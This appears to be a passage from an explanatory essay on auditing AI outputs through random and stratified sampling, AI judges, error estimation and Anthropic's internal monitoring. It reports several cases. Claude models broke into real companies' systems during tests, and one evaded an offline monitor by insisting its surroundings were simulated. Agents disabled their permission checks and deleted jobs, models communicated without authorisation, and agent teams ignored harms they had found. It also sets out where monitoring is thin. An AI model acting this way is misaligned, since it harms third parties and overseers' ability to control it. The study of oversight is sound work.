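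Markets also need somebody to decide which claims were true, which is easy for an election but hard for an AI-written page that no expert has examined. If Wikipedia's own corrections had settled the bets, someone who bet in 2009 that Jacob Isaacson was invented would have waited until 2026 to be paid.

The organiser could settle a random 1% of claims with an expert audit and cancel the other bets. Traders would then be a hundredth as likely to be paid, so the prizes would have to be a hundred times as large, $50,000 instead of $500. Settling claims by a vote would be cheaper, but traders would make money by predicting the voters' opinion, including any mistake most voters share.

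### Naming one agent to check

If a group can choose one person to act, doing so solves the volunteer's dilemma better than a reward does. The others can then safely wait, and the person chosen knows that nobody else will act. Recent experiments suggest that naming a responsible member also helps groups of AI agents.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine (a project manager and eight programmers). All the agents were Claude models. In one task, they had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much weight to give safety.

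Teams built less safe software than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and no more than about 5 for two other models.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' records of their work. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, or to try to fix the problem once they found it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety. After the researchers adjusted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference fell to 4 points.

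More than half of the original gap disappeared only when the researchers added attempted fixes to the analysis. This suggests that getting agents to look is not enough, because many teams saw the harm and did not try to fix it. The share of the gap attributed to each of the three behaviours depends on the order in which the researchers added them. The model that labelled the records also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels despite instructions to rely on quotations.

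Asking agents to review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the teams' safety score by 26 points on average. Adding a document of safety requirements brought the gain to 32 points. The document seemed to work by making the agents more cautious, since on its own it didn't lead them to test more.

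The agents probably held back for different reasons than people in the volunteer's dilemma do. Nobody charged them for acting, and Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the agents were following instructions by keeping to their assigned tasks. Having a safety lead helps in either case because it makes someone responsible for checking the whole program.

The explanation fits other work less well. When the agents built a news recommender, the teams' systems again recommended more misinformation, but the gap was only 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other models. Differences in testing, discovery and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Combining a safety lead with a document still helped most reliably, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

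## Sampling and auditing AI outputs that nobody reports

Someone has to decide which outputs to check, whether a developer pays a crowd to check them or assigns one person. If checkers review only the outputs that users flag, they see only what users have already noticed. Developers also can't calculate an error rate from flags, because the number of flags depends on both how many errors there are and how readily users report them.

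A random sample of outputs contains errors at about the same rate as the whole service, whether or not anyone has viewed or flagged those errors. An auditor who checks 1,000 random outputs and finds that 75 are wrong can estimate that 7.5% of all outputs are wrong, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. That margin is nearly the same whether the service produces a million outputs or a billion.

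### What a clean sample rules out

If an auditor finds no errors in a random sample of n outputs, the rule of three puts the true error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 300 outputs the limit is 1%, because if 1% of all outputs were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

An error rate below 1% is reassuring for spelling mistakes but not for dangerous advice. A chatbot that gives a million answers a day could make almost 10,000 dangerous mistakes in that time and still have a rate below 1%. To conclude that the rate is below one in 100,000, an auditor would need to check 300,000 random answers and find no such mistake, which would cost $1.5 million at $5 a check. The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If auditors miss half of them, finding no errors in 300 answers only supports a rate below 2%.

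When severe failures are this rare, auditors do better to search where they are likely, for example by testing the model with difficult requests or reading the answers that software scores as risky. The failure rate in such a search is a poor estimate of the overall rate unless the auditor knows how likely each output was to be chosen.

### Dividing 1,000 audits

Consider a site with a million AI-written outputs in three groups.

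| Illustrative values | Popular | Middling | Rarely viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 900,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 2,970 | 72,000 |
| Share of views | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The item-weighted error rate is 7.5%, since 74,980 of the million outputs are wrong. If views are spread evenly within each group, the view-weighted rate is 2.3%. The two rates are equally correct, but they require different audits.

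In a stratified audit, the auditor takes a separate random sample from each group. If the auditor divides 1,000 checks in proportion to views, the popular group gets 600, the middle group 300 and the rarely viewed group 100. This estimates the view-weighted rate well but the item-weighted rate badly, because the rarely viewed group contains 90% of the outputs and gets only 100 checks.

The division that best estimates the item-weighted rate comes from a formula called Neyman allocation. Each group gets audits in proportion to

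N × √(e(1 − e))

where N is the number of outputs in the group and e is its error rate. The square root measures how much the outputs in a group differ from each other. If they were all correct, or all wrong, one check would be enough. Here the formula gives about 0 audits to the popular group, 65 to the middling one and 935 to the rarely viewed one.

| Division of the audits | Popular | Middling | Rarely viewed | Margin on item-weighted rate | Margin on view-weighted rate |
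|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By views | 600 | 300 | 100 | ±4.8 points | ±0.9 points |
| By the formula | 0 | 65 | 935 | ±1.6 points | No estimate |
| At least 200 per group | 200 | 200 | 600 | ±2.0 points | ±1.1 points |

The formula does hardly any better than picking 1,000 outputs at random from the whole site, which would also give a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. But it requires error rates that the auditor has to guess in advance. With no audits in the popular group, the auditor would never find out that the guess was wrong. If a software update raised the error rate on popular outputs from 1% to 10%, the item-weighted rate would rise by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, while the view-weighted rate would rise from 2.3% to 7.7%.

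A minimum number of audits per group protects against this. With 200 audits, the auditor would expect to find about 20 errors among the popular outputs after the update, compared with two before it. The minimum slightly widens the margin of error on the item-weighted rate.

Both divisions also treat every error as equally bad. Suppose 10,000 of the rarely viewed outputs give drug doses, and an error in one of them does 100 times as much harm as an error elsewhere. The formula above would give them about 10 of the 1,000 audits. If the aim is to estimate total harm, auditors should multiply N by the harm per error, which would give the drug doses about 510 audits. The harm figures will be rough guesses, but leaving them out assumes that all errors do equal harm.

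An audit of this size measures errors but removes few of them. Even the division of the sample that concentrates on the worst group would find only about 77 of the 74,980 errors. To reduce the total, the developer has to work out what the 77 have in common and fix the cause.

### Correcting for unequal chances of selection

When some outputs are more likely to be audited than others, the auditor can correct for this by weighting each audited output by one divided by its chance of selection. When audits are allocated by views, a popular output has a 600 in 1,000 chance of selection, so each one audited stands for 1.67 outputs. A moderately viewed one stands for 330 and a rarely viewed one for 9,000.

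On average this audit finds six errors in the popular group, nine in the middling one and eight in the rarely viewed one. That is 23 errors in 1,000 audits, or 2.3%, which is the view-weighted rate because views determined how the audits were divided. With the weights applied, the errors found in the three groups represent 10, 2,970 and 72,000 errors respectively, for a total of 74,980. The same audit therefore gives both rates, but the second is fragile because one more error among the rarely viewed outputs would add 9,000 to the estimate.

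Pinterest, the image-sharing site, uses weights like these to look for rare violations of its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily sample in which a post's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from the company's safety software. The sample contains 6 to 11 times as many violations as one based on views alone, and the weights correct for the oversampling of posts with high risk scores.

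If the risk score gets worse at identifying violations, the estimate becomes less precise but stays right on average. This works only because Pinterest gives every post viewed that day some chance of selection, including posts with very low scores. Weighting cannot correct for outputs that had no chance of being selected.

Relying too heavily on the score is also a mistake. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that multiplying by the score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%, but multiplying by its fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as multiplying by the score itself. With the fourth power, the sample rarely includes a violation that the software rated as safe, and when it does, that one post is weighted to represent a very large number of others.

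### Published prevalence figures

Social media companies publish a view-weighted rate of this kind, called prevalence, which is the share of views that land on content that breaks the rules. In *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook*, Facebook (2019) explained that it counts views because content does harm by being seen, and some posts spread quickly while others stay online unseen for a long time.

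According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025. The share of posts that broke the rule on such content could be much higher or lower than these figures.

Like any view-weighted rate, prevalence is a poor measure of errors in content that few people see. If the error rate on the rarely viewed outputs in the example doubled to 16%, the view-weighted rate would rise only from 2.3% to 3.1%. Pinterest's daily measurement excludes posts that nobody viewed that day. This is reasonable for an image that does no harm until somebody sees it, but less so for an AI-written page that other software may copy.

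Measured prevalence can change because reviewers label samples differently, even if the content hasn't changed. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the same quarter. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better training for its reviewers and changes to their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. Dobi and colleagues report a similar problem at Pinterest, where day-to-day changes in the measurements often come less from sampling error than from how the labeller interprets the rules and from shifts in what people post, so labelling more posts doesn't always help.

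A company's error rate can look low or high depending on the denominator. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives its precision on Facebook, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct, as about 91% at the end of June 2026, so about one action in eleven was a mistake. Both figures can be true because Meta takes action against only a tiny share of all content. Human labellers also make mistakes in these measurements, so Meta may have two people review the same item and a third settle any disagreement.

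User reports are a poor measure of how prevalent violations are. At Pinterest, reports and prevalence are only weakly correlated across rules. Dobi and colleagues point out that people don't report content they were looking for, and that rare violations produce too few reports to show a trend.

### Estimating errors that nobody found

A site that has a list of errors can sometimes estimate how many are missing from it. One method is to seed errors deliberately, which tests the checkers as well as giving them an incentive. Suppose volunteers catch three of 50 seeded errors in a month and also find 30 real ones. If they catch real errors at the same 6% rate, there were about 500 real errors and they missed about 470.

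The estimate is rough. Catching three of 50 planted errors is compatible with a true catch rate of about 1% to 17%, so the total could be between 180 and 2,400. The estimate is also too low if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones, which is likely when the planted ones are simple changes to names and dates. In a private chatbot, the developer can plant errors in the reviewers' queue instead of in users' answers, so that the test misleads nobody.

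Another method compares two lists. Biologists use it to count fish, by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose user flags identify 200 errors, a separate check identifies 150, and 10 errors are on both lists. The flags caught 10 of the 150 errors found by the separate check, or one in fifteen. If they caught the same share of all errors, there must be about

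200 × 150 / 10 = 3,000

errors in total. The two lists together contain 340 different errors, so about 2,660 are on neither. With an overlap of only 10, chance alone could put the true total anywhere between about 1,700 and 6,200.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an error more likely to be on the other. Distributed oversight usually breaks this assumption, because different groups notice the same striking, widely seen errors. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 errors are of this kind and the other 2,700 are obscure. Users flag 150 of the striking errors and 50 of the obscure ones. Journalists find 120 of the striking errors and 30 of the obscure ones.

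These lists still have 200 and 150 errors, but about 61 errors now appear on both, almost all of them salient. The formula gives a total of about 500, a sixth of the true number. The two groups have found most of the errors that are easy to notice, but the large overlap makes it look as if they have found most of the errors overall.

Lists can also overlap too little. If one group reads only English outputs and the other reads only French ones, the lists won't overlap and the formula will give an infinite total. But the more common problem is probably that groups pay attention to the same kinds of outputs, and a third or fourth list from people with the same habits won't solve it.

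A random audit can supply a suitable second list because it doesn't favour salient errors. If the audit found 150 errors, about 15 would be salient and 135 obscure. Users would have flagged half of the salient ones and about one in 54 of the obscure ones, so the two lists would overlap by about 10 errors. The formula would again give a total of 3,000. Auditors still have to recognise the errors, and every estimate omits those that neither users nor auditors can recognise.

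### AI reviewers that read everything

An AI reviewer can read every output, so it can spot errors even in outputs that few people see. It can also label samples much more cheaply than people can. Dobi and colleagues say using language models cut Pinterest's cost per thousand labels by about 95%, and that the system processes more than a million posts a day. In March 2026, Meta said AI would help measure prevalence in later reports.

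Reviewing every output puts every error in front of a reviewer, but the reviewer may not recognize it. A model that reviews answers may have learned the same false claims, from the same web pages, as the model that wrote the answers. Its instructions can also make it lenient.

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested an AI judge that saw a few examples of correct judgements, then accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted far more answers than people did. On one set of questions, this raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points, although the answers were the same. Examples that were mostly rejections had no such effect. The experiment used only one pair of models, but the result matters for auditing because most outputs of a good system are correct, so examples picked at random will be mostly acceptances.

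Anthropic found a more serious failure when it investigated four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic ran its new offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on records of the incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody real was being harmed. The offline monitors caught the other incidents, and separate live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

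People therefore need to check a random sample of the AI reviewer's work. Suppose an AI reviewer reads all one million outputs in the worked example, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct outputs. It marks 5.4% of the outputs as wrong, although 7.5% are wrong. People then check 1,000 randomly chosen outputs for the developer. On average, the AI has marked 54 of these as wrong, and the people mark 75. The AI's count is too low by 21 in 1,000, so the developer adds 2.1 percentage points to 5.4% and gets 7.5%.

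This method is called prediction-powered inference:

corrected rate = AI's rate on all outputs − (AI's rate in the sample − people's rate in the sample)

The corrected rate is right on average, however biased the AI is. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the rate's precision depends on the size of the two samples and on how often the AI and the people disagree. In this example, the margin of error is about 1.2 points, compared with 1.6 for the same 1,000 human checks without the AI. Getting to 1.2 points with people alone would take about 1,800 checks, so having the AI review a million outputs saves about 800 human checks, and a more accurate AI would save more.

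The sample has to be random. Companies may prefer to have people check only the outputs the AI flagged, because most of the errors are there. In the example, people would confirm that 45 of the 54 flagged outputs are wrong and never see the 30 errors the AI missed. They would conclude that 4.5% of outputs are wrong, which is further from the truth than the AI's own figure.

Correcting an AI judge's scores can also change which of two systems looks better. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example of a student who tests whether a plain-writing mode improves a chatbot's answers. The AI judge's scores show no effect, but the judge tends to score long answers higher, and plain writing makes answers shorter. The student labels 15 random answers from each version without knowing which version they came from. Once the scores are corrected using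 these labels, they show that the plain-writing mode helps.

Pinterest can use an older formula, in which r is the share of violations that the AI catches and f is the share of acceptable posts that it wrongly flags:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

When violations are rare, false alarms are the main source of error in the measured rate. If 0.1% of views are of violating posts, and the AI catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly twice the true one, and about half of everything flagged is a false alarm. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards and corrects it when false alarms grow large relative to the measured rate. It estimates the AI's catch rate and false-alarm rate from a random sample that people check, drawn in the same way as the main one.

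These corrections don't help much with rare, severe failures. Suppose people check 1,000 random outputs that the AI approved and find no dangerous ones. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the approved outputs could still be dangerous, or about 3,000 in a million. Planted failures are a better test here because the developer can make as many as it needs.

### What Anthropic samples

Anthropic has published unusually specific figures on how much of its internal model use it checks for signs that a model is acting against its instructions or its developers' interests. Because the figures cover internal use, they don't give an error rate for customers' chats. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the monitoring in an appendix, and a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the sampling rates.

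| Internal traffic | What the AI monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answers in common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other reasoning and answers that involve tools | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic that involves tools | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

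This stratified audit sets its sampling rate roughly in line with the expected risk. A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers. From those cases, researchers can tell how often the monitor raises false alarms, but not how often it misses real problems.

The weak point of this approach is that it relies on a guess about where the risk lies. According to the blog, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If the monitor samples single steps at that rate, it has about a 63% chance of reading at least one step of a 500-step run. But a single step may look like an ordinary part of a security exercise.

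Some AI use could not be sampled because it wasn't logged. Anthropic wasn't logging the use of one employee, who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone, but they might not have noticed if an agent had quietly copied something instead.

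Another gap lasted eleven months, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company's filters for dangerous biology were off for outside contractors during that time. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged, so the record looked the same as if nobody had asked anything dangerous. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts it still had. Apart from authorised testing, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

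The search for the break-ins shows how hard it is to find a few cases in a large archive. Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August while preparing material for outside investigators. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

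Finding all four incidents again is encouraging but weak evidence that the scan misses little. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and the designers of this one already knew what the four looked like. A random check of the transcripts that the first stage passed over would also be inconclusive. If 1,000 of them proved harmless, there could still be as many as 1.4 million harmful ones among those passed over, by the rule of three. Planting several kinds of incidents would reveal more about what the scan can miss.

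METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment part of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities are still limited, and they gave less credit to the company's safeguards. They judged the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that the company left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggests.

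Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. METR has a separate agreement covering the break-ins, which gives it access to transcripts and staff. In an earlier test, which in effect seeded errors for the monitoring to catch, a METR employee spent three weeks looking for ways around it and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

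Even a good monitor is useful only if people act on its findings. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar cites OpenAI's admission that one of its teams had noticed unauthorised communication by its models in late May. Nobody escalated the matter as significant, a failure that reading a larger share of the transcripts would not have fixed.

### Private conversations

Pinterest can sample posts without looking at who viewed them, but auditing a chatbot's answers means reading conversations that people may have expected to stay private, including questions about their health, their marriages or their employers' secrets. The developer can read only a small sample. If it reads 1,000 of a million conversations, chosen at random, each has a one in a thousand chance of being read. But every conversation has to be eligible for selection, and the developer has to keep them all until it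 draws the sample.

Storage is already a point of conflict. According to the blog on Anthropic's report, the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because someone planning an attack can spread the work over many requests that look harmless one at a time. The company says it caught several real attacks only by looking across requests. The change would override the choice of customers who have opted to have nothing stored. If the developer exempts those customers, auditors can't sample their conversations, and the audit's findings won't cover them.

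Asking for consent protects privacy but makes the sample less representative. Suppose 20% of users agree to let auditors read their chats, and 2% of the answers they get are wrong. The other 80% use the chatbot for more sensitive and difficult questions, and 5% of their answers are wrong. The overall error rate is 4.4%, but even a perfect audit of the volunteers' chats would find a rate of 2%.

An AI reviewer could read the conversations and pass on only a count of errors, which would expose less to the company's staff, but somebody would still have to check a random sample of its judgements. Auditors could instead write their own questions on the subjects users ask about and check the answers. They wouldn't have to read anyone's conversations, but their questions will be cleaner than real ones and will leave out the long exchanges in which a user's mistaken assumptions build up. Auditors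 who do read real chats may not know enough about the user's situation to tell whether the advice was right.

### Which outputs to leave unchecked

Checking every output by hand would often cost more than the errors do. At $5 a check, reading all 900,000 rarely viewed outputs in the example would cost $4.5 million and find 72,000 errors, or $62.50 per error. If a typical error wastes a few minutes and does 50 cents of harm, all 72,000 together do $36,000 of harm, which doesn't justify spending $4.5 million to prevent it.

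The money may do more good if it is spent on checking popular outputs. Each one gets 5,400 times as many views as a rarely viewed output and has an eighth of the error rate, so checking it prevents 675 times as many misled views, if errors in both would otherwise last equally long. Reading the 1,000 popular outputs costs $5,000 and finds ten errors, at $500 each, which is more per error than for rarely viewed outputs. Where readers can recognise and fix the errors, those in popular outputs won't last nearly as long, and most of this advantage disappears.

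AI review can be cheap enough to justify checking rarely viewed outputs. If it costs 2 cents per output and catches 60% of errors, and each error causes 50 cents of harm, checking a rarely viewed output prevents an average of 2.4 cents of harm. The 0.4-cent difference must also cover the cost of handling false alarms, so it leaves little to pay people to confirm what the AI finds.

Leaving outputs unchecked is easier to defend if the developer keeps sampling a few of them. Auditing 300 of the rarely viewed outputs each month would cost $1,500 and would probably reveal a jump in the error rate from 8% to 16%, but not a small number of disastrous errors. If one in a thousand errors did $100,000 of damage, the average harm per error would be at least $100, and checking all 900,000 outputs by hand would be worth the money. A month's sample contains about 24 errors, so the samples would probably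 include none of the disastrous ones for years. The developer therefore has to decide which outputs are low-stakes mainly from their subject and who relies on them. On those grounds, it can leave a page of film trivia unchecked but needs to check a page of drug doses even if few people open it.
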